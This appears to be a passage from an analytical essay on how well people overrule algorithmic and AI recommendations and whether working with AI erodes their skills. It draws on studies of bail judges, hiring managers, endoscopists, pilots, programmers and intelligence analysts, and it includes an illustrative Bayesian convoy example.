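About one judge in ten beat the algorithm, and luck does not seem to explain the differences between judges. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that performance in the first half predicted performance in the second (a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for noise).

The better judges overrode recommendations about as often as the others and had no more years of experience. Political affiliation, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor made no clear difference either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The lack of a link with experience fits the finding that radiologists' experience did not predict how much they gained from AI, and it should discourage courts from giving discretion only to senior judges.

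The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using the facts the algorithm also had. The two imitations performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so whatever else they considered was helping them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

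The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither is very informative about risk. They were more lenient towards defendants with warning signs in the court officer's notes, even though those signs do predict misconduct. They set money bail more often, while the better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. After an unrelated defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and less to race.

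These contrasts are less precise than they sound, because the data could not reliably show which individual judges matched or beat the algorithm. The better group includes everyone with at least a 10% chance of having done so, and some of them probably did worse. Including them would tend to hide real differences between good and bad judges, though, and the differences that emerged point in a consistent direction. Skill at overriding here meant knowing which extra facts to ignore as well as which to use.

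### Managers and a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers also had CVs and interviews, and could hire whomever they liked. The firms cared a great deal about how long people stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and the first few weeks were paid training.

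The test helped firms keep new workers about 25% longer. To measure overrides, Hoffman and colleagues counted how often a manager passed over a better-rated applicant to hire someone else, then divided this by the maximum number of times that could have happened with those applicants. The average was 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in the exception rate was associated with stays about 6% shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. The test also helped less where managers made more exceptions. It lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above that average.

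This comparison does not show whether the rejected applicants would have done better. Managers who made many exceptions might have had unusually weak "green" applicants. They might also have hired a "yellow" only after every "green" had turned the job down, which the data cannot show because they do not include job offers. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and the firm hired later. "Greens" stayed about 14% longer than the "reds" hired ahead of them, and "yellows" about 12% longer. "Greens" passed over for "yellows" stayed only 4% longer, which could be chance. Applicants who are still available and wanted a month later may differ from those who are not, but if the managers had been right to make these exceptions, the applicants they hired first should have stayed longer.

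Managers who made more exceptions did not get higher output per hour, at least among the quarter or so of workers for whom Hoffman and colleagues had records. This is evidence against the idea that managers were giving up long stays for better work. Some individual exceptions were surely wise, and a manager with good private information would also make more of them. But more exceptions went with worse results on average, so the managers' mistakes or biases outweighed whatever they gained from interviews. The jobs were simple and solitary, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's impressions may be worth more where the work is complex.

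### Doctors and drug-safety alerts

Prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations, and doctors dismiss most of them. The dismissal rate alone is weak evidence about their judgement. Many alerts concern risks the doctor already knows about and has accepted, and software that warns about every possible interaction will often be wrong about the particular patient.

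Hospitals can check whether dismissals are sound by asking reviewers to read the patient's chart and judge each one "appropriate" or not. This substitutes an expert's opinion for the unseen outcome. It also produces a misleading number if the reviewers read only the dismissed alerts. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 alerts warrant a change of prescription. A doctor who dismisses 900 at random will be right in 95% of dismissals and will miss 45 of the important alerts. A careful doctor who also dismisses 900 but heeds 40 of the important ones will be right in about 99% and miss 10. Their shares of appropriate dismissals differ by only four percentage points, although the first doctor misses more than four times as many important alerts.

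Research on clinical guidelines raises similar doubts about whether doctors depart from advice for good reasons. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues, which found that differences in how much patients stood to benefit did not justify most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, and that many doctors' choices were no better than random. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. This could be because doctors know when a guideline does not fit, or because they are overconfident about their own families. A guideline is easier to ignore than an alert that blocks the screen, so neither study shows how well doctors choose which alerts to dismiss.

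### Patriot crews in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined these incidents and a third in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. Its full report is classified, but the public summary describes a combination of failures.

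The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes even to their own headquarters, so a crew could be "very much alone". The Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, in which a crew would have no time to deliberate. But in Iraq, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

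In those conditions, even a very accurate system will raise many false alarms. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the system made one million such observations and mistook an aircraft for a missile once in 100,000, it would raise ten false alarms alongside the nine real alarms. More than half of its missile warnings would be false, so a crew trained to trust the system would be wrong to trust those warnings, even though it is right about friendly aircraft 99.999% of the time.

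The Patriot crews had the authority to overrule the system but were poorly equipped to do so. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who has worked with air-defence systems for more than 35 years. To reject a missile warning, an operator would have needed to suspect that the track was really an aircraft, then confirm this without relying on the Patriot's own classification. Training that teaches people to trust the software gives them little practice in suspecting errors, and the batteries' isolation made independent confirmation difficult.

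The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training to support it. Those changes matter at least as much as the control, because a crew that can overrule the system but cannot tell a friendly jet from a missile might just as easily let a real missile through. The Patriots intercepted at least eight of the nine missiles, so needless overrides could have done serious harm.

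### Information, feedback, time and freedom

| | Independent information | Feedback on past overrides | Time | Freedom to depart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Call screeners** | The call and the correct records | Not reported | Enough to check the records | Needed approval to reject a mandatory flag | Rejected wrong flags more often than right ones |
| **Bail judges** | Notes in a short report | None on the people they detained | Hearings under five minutes | Complete | About 90% did worse than the algorithm |
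| **Hiring managers** | CVs and interviews | Little, as they rarely supervised their hires | Up to four months for most hires | Complete | More exceptions, shorter stays |
| **Patriot crews** | Very little | Not reported | Very little | Limited by a largely automatic protocol | Shot down two friendly aircraft |

The screeners look best in this table partly because they had the easiest errors to catch. They could open records that contradicted the faulty scores, whereas the judges had to predict human behaviour better than a working model. Researchers also graded the screeners against a corrected score, but graded the judges against what defendants later did. The screeners might look worse in a study that graded them by what later happened to every child.

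Having information the machine lacks is not enough to improve on its recommendations. The hiring managers met their applicants and still made worse choices when they departed from the test. Unlike a record of earlier calls about a child, which has a known bearing on risk, an impression from an interview might mean anything, and a manager who never learns how long previous hires stayed can't check whether such impressions were right. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving managers more feedback on their hires, and Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges about the released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. Both proposals are sensible, but neither study tested them. Feedback on released defendants alone could also make judges harsher, since they would hear about every mistaken release but no needless detentions.

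More time would probably have helped the Patriot crews. It is harder to say whether it would have helped the judges, who usually decided from the written report before the hearing began. The managers were in less of a hurry, but their exceptions still did badly.

People can also feel more or less free to overrule a recommendation than they formally are. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal, while misconduct hardly changed. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations of leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, and suggests that judges expect less blame for a mistake when the algorithm recommended it.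 If so, judges sometimes follow a recommendation to protect themselves, whatever they think of its accuracy. The screeners had the opposite arrangement. Rejecting a mandatory flag took extra effort, but a supervisor who approved the rejection shared responsibility for it.

Another advantage was that the screeners had learned to judge calls from the raw records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who joined after August 2016, and had always worked with a score, would have done as well. Bainbridge reported the same worry about the first automated plants, which relied on people who had once run them by hand.

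## Does working with AI erode the skills needed to check it?

A call screener who has always worked with a risk score may never learn to judge a call without one. A veteran who learned on the raw records might lose that ability, or keep it but stop making the effort. Both would do worse on a day when the tool failed. A screener whose ability and effort had not changed would also do worse if that day's calls were harder.

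People's performance without AI can look worse because they have lost a skill, never learned it, are making less effort, or are working on different cases. Only the loss of a skill counts as deskilling. Practice without AI should restore a lost skill, but it doesn't address a change in the cases, and people who are making less effort need a reason to try harder.

Each reason also has different effects. A lost skill should stay lost after the AI is removed, until the person practises again. Reduced effort should recover much sooner, and should show up in measures such as time spent looking. Beginners who never acquired a skill have no earlier results to compare, so researchers have to compare beginners who trained with AI to those who trained without it. If the drop comes from a difference in the cases, results should be lower both with and without the AI, and the drop should disappear if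 everyone takes the same test before and after.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of search quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. The AI in these studies analyses the video live and marks anything that looks like a polyp.

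Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a trial, the system then ran automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in roughly the three months before installation and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures after the change. The 19 endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before installation and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

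Two descriptions of the study go further than its data. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* presents the study as showing how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* quotes a companion commentary by Omer Ahmad of University College London, who called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

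The study's patients changed halfway through, when Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to treat people on their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. But the total workload may have risen much less than these figures suggest, because the extra patients took slots that had gone to screening patients, whom the study did not count. The change in the kind of patient is a more serious concern than the workload.

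The patient differences that Budzyń and colleagues measured do not explain the fall. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. The later patients were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and the endoscopists found adenomas in 14.8% of patients under 60 and 35.6% of older ones. But for age alone to lower the overall rate by six points, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points, and a three-year shift in the median suggests a much smaller drop. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

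The patient groups may still have differed in ways that weren't measured. The adjustment split patients by age only at 60, and the reason for the procedure was unknown for more than a third of them. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some confounding probably remains, and adds that it is unclear from the paper whether all of the later patients were randomly assigned to procedures without AI.

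The procedures done with AI offer a partial check, because a change in the patients should have lowered detection in those procedures too. Detection with AI was apparently lower than expected. The endoscopists found an adenoma in 25.3% of 734 procedures with AI, compared with 28.4% when they worked alone before the system arrived, though chance could account for that gap. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about eight points, so the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4% if neither the patients nor the doctors had changed.

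Budzyń and colleagues interpret this differently, and the Polish data fit both interpretations. They suggest that the endoscopists' own searching had become so much worse that the AI could not make up the difference. They also suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit because the doctors in their control groups had already used it. Zhou replies that the claim about earlier trials is hard to support without checking whether the control doctors in each trial had used AI.

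A group of centres without AI would have helped to separate them. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study that had such a group, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. At 97 hospitals without the AI device, detection fell from 51.8% to 51.1% over the same period, which the researchers could allow for when measuring the device's effect. Nobody knows how detection changed in early 2022 at Polish centres that had no AI.

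*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics also find the secondary results hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. Endoscopists found advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal kind, at about the same rate before the change (0.062 per procedure) as after it (0.063). This is weaker evidence against skill loss than it seems, because a doctor who searches less carefully will probably miss small growths first. The steady rate also counts slightly against a change in the patients as the explanation, because healthier patients should have fewer adenomas of every kind. But these rates are based on only about 49 advanced adenomas before the change and 41 after, too few to settle either question.

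### Lost skill or less effort?

Even if the endoscopists did get worse, lack of practice is an unconvincing explanation. They performed 648 diagnostic procedures without AI in the second period, less than a fifth fewer than in the first. The study counted an average of about 39 procedures with AI per endoscopist, which is few compared with the thousands each had performed over a career. Osmani doubted that clinicians with such long experience could lose a skill in three months, and wondered whether they had changed their habits instead.

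Budzyń and colleagues use the word "deskilling" in their title, but their explanation is mostly about effort. They suppose that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they decide without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was marking polyps, and one by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Both experiments are consistent with reduced effort or attention, but neither tested whether people search worse when they know they won't have AI help, which would be needed to explain the Polish result.

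The researchers worked from past records and had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back. This data could have helped explain why endoscopists found less after the AI arrived. Shorter inspections would have suggested haste or less effort. If inspections took just as long, a change in skill or in the patients would have been a more likely explanation.

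In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". If software reliably finds polyps, endoscopists may focus less on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. That shift would be sensible while the software is running but bad when it is off. Whether it happens is also only a conjecture, since nobody measured those other parts of the job.

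The size of the fall varied widely between people. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the men's fall could easily be chance. The rate fell at all four centres, but by less than one percentage point at one and by 12 points at the centre that had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean may explain the largest falls. It would not explain why the average fell. In a reply printed with the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the work "hypothesis-generating" and say that researchers still need to determine whether the effect is genuine.

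### Norway and Japan

Yuichi Mori, the senior author of the Polish study, also worked on a trial that found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require a laboratory to identify the type of polyp.

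The six experienced endoscopists found such a polyp in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The odds ratio is 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). With a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval corresponds to a later rate of about 23% to 31%. The trial therefore narrowly rules out a fall of six percentage points, but not a fall of five.

The seven less experienced endoscopists' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. After it was gone, their rate was 36.3%, but this probably doesn't reflect lasting improvement. The three who had started with the lowest rates did only 56 of the 476 procedures in the final phase, so the stronger ones pulled the average up. When Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between endoscopists, the odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34).

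No change is an ambiguous result for people who are still learning. Their final phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and without AI they might have improved in that time. If so, the AI prevented that improvement, and the trial could not detect the loss. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies, so there may have been little left to gain. An editorial that Calafiore describes raises the same concern about American trainees, who might come to rely on the software and not reveal a lack of skill until it is taken away.

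In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre in Japan from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. After matching similar patients, the researchers analysed 2,356 procedures with AI and the same number without. They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, which rises when endoscopists beat a target rate and falls when they miss it. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived improved over time, and those who had found fewer showed no significant change.

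*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, welcomes the result but warns that the study took place at a single centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the AI system on its research team. The editorial also wrongly says that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists; all 19 were highly experienced. Pedersen and colleagues add that three years is long enough for endoscopists to improve for reasons unrelated to AI. That improvement could hide a small loss of skill.

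The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) notes that the endoscopists found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI, and also found more adenomas of 6 mm and above there. It suggests that AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. That would impair their performance while using AI, but would not be evidence of lost skill. However, endoscopists seldom overlook a cancer, so a difference this large may also mean that the patients in the two kinds of room differed despite the matching. If so, the comparison over time is also less reliable.

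| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Endoscopists** | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced | One centre, no novices |
| **Use of AI** | On some days, for about three months | Throughout one phase, then removed | In half of the rooms, for three years |
| **Unaided work measured** | While AI use continued on other days | Before AI and after its removal | While AI use continued in other rooms |
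| **Outcome** | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | Adenoma detection over time |
| **Compared with** | The same endoscopists before AI | The same endoscopists before AI | The centre's own earlier results |
| **Unaided result** | 28.4% to 22.4%; odds ratio 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%; odds ratio 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | No decline |

The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than their conclusions do. Even if both studies had measured the same outcome, odds ratios as far apart as 0.69 and 0.93 would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The outcomes also differ in a way that could matter, because the Norwegian count leaves out most of the smallest growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Repici and colleagues in which AI mainly helped endoscopists find adenomas smaller than 10 mm, many of them no bigger than 5 mm. If endoscopists come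 to rely on AI to find the smallest growths, those are the ones they would miss without it.

Pedersen and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a harmful effect might last only as long as endoscopists keep using AI. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish fall would then be real but temporary, so it would not be deskilling. The Japanese study makes this less likely, because its endoscopists also moved between rooms with and without AI, for much longer, and did not get worse.

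The experienced Norwegians may also have been at little risk of losing skill, because they may hardly have relied on the AI. Their detection rate with it was 26.7%, no better than without it. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026). Most of those late in their careers had stopped using the software because they found its marks distracting and of little value, while beginners relied on it much more. If that holds elsewhere, studies of veterans who can ignore the AI will tend to find no erosion, even if their juniors are losing skill.

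Only the Polish study found a decline, and it had the shortest exposure to AI, with a national disruption in the middle of that period. The colonoscopy evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that a few months of AI use destroys a long-practised skill. All three studies are compatible with a smaller loss, or one that takes many years.

### Pilots and accountants

Colonoscopy tests deskilling under mild conditions, because endoscopists using AI still do the whole job, steering the camera and looking at every part of the bowel. An autopilot, by contrast, takes over work from the pilot, which is the situation Bainbridge had in mind when she argued that skills decay without use.

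Margondai and colleagues regard aviation as the best-established example. They report that Casner and colleagues (2014) found that automation left pilots' manual motor skills largely intact but weakened the cognitive skills involved in flying by hand: keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Pilots' minds also wandered more.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann's study of manual flying and recent practice, as evidence that too much automation has diminished pilots' manual skills too. This is compatible with Casner's result, since a manual skill can fade without practice and still hold up better than the thinking that goes with it. The thinking matters more for someone who has to overrule a recommendation. Radiologists and intelligence analysts have no controls to handle, and their work consists almost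 entirely of noticing, diagnosing and deciding. Casner's finding that manual skills held up better therefore does not help them much, and the decline in thinking skills concerns most of their job.

Accounting is closer to this kind of work. Scientific American describes a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When the system was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Three of the four explanations fit this case badly. The tasks were routine, so unusually hard cases are an unlikely cause, and people who have forgotten a procedure cannot recover it by trying harder. The accountants had known how to do the work before. They lacked practice because the system had been doing the work for them.

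This suggests that people keep most of their practice when software marks a spot on an image while they go on searching, but lose it when software carries out the task and hands over the result. The same product can have either effect, depending on how people use it. A radiologist still practises when reading the mammogram before looking at the AI's result, but practises much less when glancing for a few seconds at images tagged "normal". No study has yet compared the two kinds of software over the same number of years, so this distinction is an inference from very different professions.

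### Learning with a language model

A programmer can ask a language model to explain how a piece of software works or simply to write the code. In a 2026 trial, Shen and Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic tested how using AI affects learning. According to Scientific American, 52 software engineers had to complete a basic coding task using a programming library that was new to them. All of them could search the web and read instructions. The researchers also prompted half of them, chosen at random, to use an AI assistant.

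Afterwards everyone took a quiz on what they had learned. The engineers with the assistant averaged 50%, and those without it averaged 67%. The assisted group did particularly badly on questions that asked them to diagnose errors in code. This is evidence that the engineers with the assistant learned less. Lost knowledge can't explain the gap because none of them had used the library before, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much beforehand.

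The quiz's error questions are the most relevant if programmers are expected to check AI-written code. An engineer who has let an assistant write the code may have a working program but little idea of how it could fail. But the average score combines people who used the assistant in different ways. Someone who asked it to explain the library would presumably learn more than someone who copied its answer, so the average is a poor guide to the effects of careful use. The engineers also took the quiz right after a single task, and anyone who had to maintain that code for the next six months would have more chances to learn.

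Effort may matter as much as learning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments that linked AI help with giving up sooner and doing worse on one's own. The first effect could cause the second. Someone who abandons a problem early may still know how to solve it, and might do so with some encouragement. Researchers could test this by paying some participants to keep working. If the performance gap closed, that would show they still had the skill.

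Margondai and colleagues also cite a survey of everyday AI use by Lee and colleagues, in which those of the 319 knowledge workers who had more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. Both measures were self-reported, and the same correlation would appear without any loss of skill if workers trusted the AI more on easy tasks, which require little thought.

Research on earlier tools is somewhat reassuring. Two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that generative AI might break this pattern, because a calculator only does the arithmetic, while a language model can also compose the argument. Their hypothesis fits the dividing line that the accountants suggest, since students with a calculator still had to work out which sum to do.

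### From an afternoon to a career

Short experiments are good for testing some of the four explanations and useless for others. People can learn less or stop trying within an hour, and random assignment allows researchers to show that AI was the cause. But a skill that took years to build won't erode that quickly. If an expert does worse immediately after a brief session with AI, the cause is probably attention, effort or a changed way of working rather than deskilling.

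The experiments show that a harmful process can start but not where it ends, so multiplying a short-term effect by the length of a career is unreliable. The 17-point gap in Shen and Tamkin's quiz could widen if engineers learned every new library the same way, because each half-understood tool makes the next one harder to grasp. It could also shrink as they had to fix failures in their own programs. People who give up quickly after their first session with an assistant may adjust after a hundred.

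Long studies, by contrast, make it hard to isolate the cause of any loss of skill. Over a decade the accountants' colleagues, duties and software must all have changed, and researchers rarely find a similar group that kept working by hand. To measure a slow loss of skill, an employer would have to test workers repeatedly without the tool for years and compare them with such a group. The study of veterans' hospitals had a comparison group, but Calafiore does not report how endoscopists who had the device performed without it.

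### Unaided skill and the machine's mistakes

None of these studies tested whether people became worse at overruling a wrong recommendation, so even a perfect measure of unaided skill would not answer the main question. In colonoscopy, the AI can err by failing to mark a polyp or by marking normal tissue.

Catching a polyp that the AI hasn't marked takes the same searching that an endoscopist does without AI, so a fall in the unaided detection rate is a reason to worry about omission errors. How much to worry depends on which polyps the endoscopist no longer finds. In the Polish study, the fall meant that endoscopists found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per thousand, but the detection rate doesn't show which kinds of adenoma they stopped finding. If the AI reliably marks those adenomas, endoscopists would catch as many of its misses as before, and the loss would matter only when the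 AI was off. If they are faint growths that the AI also tends to miss, the human check has become weaker where patients need it.

Dismissing a false mark is a different skill, and working with AI may improve it. Barkun and colleagues cite studies that counted 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of them very brief. The mid-career endoscopists they interviewed said they had needed time to get used to the marks and had then learned to ignore the false ones. Nobody checked whether the marks they ignored were false. Still, a person who has watched a system make hundreds of mistakes knows something about it that unaided practice would not teach. Months of use could therefore make an endoscopist worse at searching but more familiar with the system's mistakes, and their overrides could become better or worse.

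Shen and Tamkin's error questions come closest to measuring what a reviewer does, but people answering them know there is an error to find. An engineer reviewing code from a colleague or an AI assistant doesn't know whether it contains an error, and most of the code is fine, so the engineer may override correct code as well as miss faults.

Hospitals could fill this gap without waiting a decade. Before installing the software, a centre could show its endoscopists recorded procedures in which some of the AI's marks are missing or misplaced, and count correct and needless overrides. It could repeat the test a year later with new recordings of similar difficulty, and a centre without the software could run both tests for comparison. A fall in d′, which measures how well endoscopists distinguish the AI's errors from its correct output, at the first centre alone would be evidence that working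 with AI had damaged their ability to check it.

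## Do structured analytic techniques help analysts catch a machine's errors?

Intelligence analysts who doubt a machine's judgement usually can't check it directly, the way an endoscopist can look again at tissue marked on the screen. They usually have only incomplete reports, some of which may be deliberately false, and may not learn for years who was right. Agencies therefore try to improve analysts' reasoning, mainly by teaching structured analytic techniques.

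Many of these techniques go back to Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who studied what psychologists had learned about how people misjudge evidence. Analysts at first treated the techniques as optional. That changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken judgement, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, notes that the US Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 requires analysts to use structured techniques. Britain made similar reforms.

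*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, RAND Corporation, 2016) lists the errors that the techniques are meant to correct. Analysts may look for evidence that confirms what they already believe (confirmation bias) or anchor on the first important thing they read. They may assume that foreign leaders think as their own leaders would, or go along with colleagues to avoid conflict. None of these errors involves a machine, but a machine's answer can easily trigger the first two. An analyst who sees "attack likely" at the top of the screen before opening any reports may anchor on that answer and look for evidence that confirms it.

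### The key assumptions check and ACH

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what they are taking for granted and question each item. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper built around such a check. The paper identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement, set out the evidence for and against each, and considered what would follow if that assumption were wrong or no longer true. Analysts checking a machine's warning might list the assumptions that its sensors covered the whole area, that its developers trained it on exercises as well as attacks, and that no adversary was feeding it false signals.

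The analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is more elaborate. Heuer designed it to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and collecting support for it. It has eight steps:

1. List all the plausible hypotheses, which should exclude one another.
2. List the evidence relevant to any of them.
3. Draw a matrix with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, often from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
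4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column, and tentatively favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or meant something else.
7. Report the conclusion, including how likely the alternatives are.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine it.

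The fifth step, the unusual one, resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's view that observations can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but a single report rarely refutes a claim about what a particular army is doing this week.

### A convoy near the border

Suppose an AI system reports that a military convoy signals an attack. The analyst considers two alternatives, an exercise and a resupply run, and fills in this invented matrix:

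| Evidence | Attack | Exercise | Resupply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The convoy drove towards the border at night | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It carries bridging equipment | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Soldiers are still going on leave | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| The army announced an exercise last month | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Negative ratings, without the system** | **−2** | **−1** | **−2** |
| The system judges that an attack is coming | 2 | −1 | −1 |
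| **Negative ratings, with the system** | **−2** | **−2** | **−3** |

Without the system's judgement, ACH points to an exercise. Adding that judgement as one more item of evidence produces a tie between an exercise and an attack. This is already better than treating the judgement as the answer, because the analyst has to ask how likely the system would be to report an attack if the convoy were only on exercise.

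The night drive looks suspicious, but it fits every hypothesis and so tells the analyst nothing about which is true. A likelihood ratio expresses this exactly. It divides the probability of seeing the evidence under one hypothesis by its probability under another:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{exercise})}.$$

If 80% of attacking convoys and 80% of exercising convoys drive at night, the ratio of the two percentages is 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the analyst's starting odds by this ratio, so seeing a convoy drive at night leaves the odds unchanged.

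Now suppose the system reports an attack for 80% of real attacks and for 20% of exercises. Its report has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of an attack. Whether that should alarm anyone depends on how common attacks are. If exercises are 20 times as common, then

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{exercise} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{1}{20} \times 4 = \frac{1}{5}.$$

Given the report, an exercise is still five times as likely as an attack. An analyst who forgot how rare attacks are would conclude from the same report that an attack was four times as likely as an exercise. The Patriot crews in Iraq faced a similar problem because they saw far more friendly aircraft than missiles.

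The eight steps don't include weighing these starting odds, or base rates. Under the scoring rule, the army's announcement also has no effect on any total, because it doesn't count against any hypothesis. But such an announcement might be three times as likely before an exercise as before an attack, which would considerably strengthen the case for an exercise.

### Counting the machine twice

The system presumably based its judgement on something. If it read the same reports of bridging equipment and night driving that the analyst has already entered, its judgement repeats them. For a report *r* and a machine judgement *m*, the correct combined ratio is

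$$\frac{P(r \mid \text{attack})}{P(r \mid \text{exercise})} \times \frac{P(m \mid r, \text{attack})}{P(m \mid r, \text{exercise})}.$$

If the system's judgement depends only on *r*, the second fraction is 1, so the machine adds no evidence once the analyst has weighed the report properly. It may still be useful if it prompts the analyst to reread the report or interprets such reports better than the analyst does. But it should get its own row only for what it adds, such as intercepts the analyst has not seen or patterns learned from thousands of other convoys.

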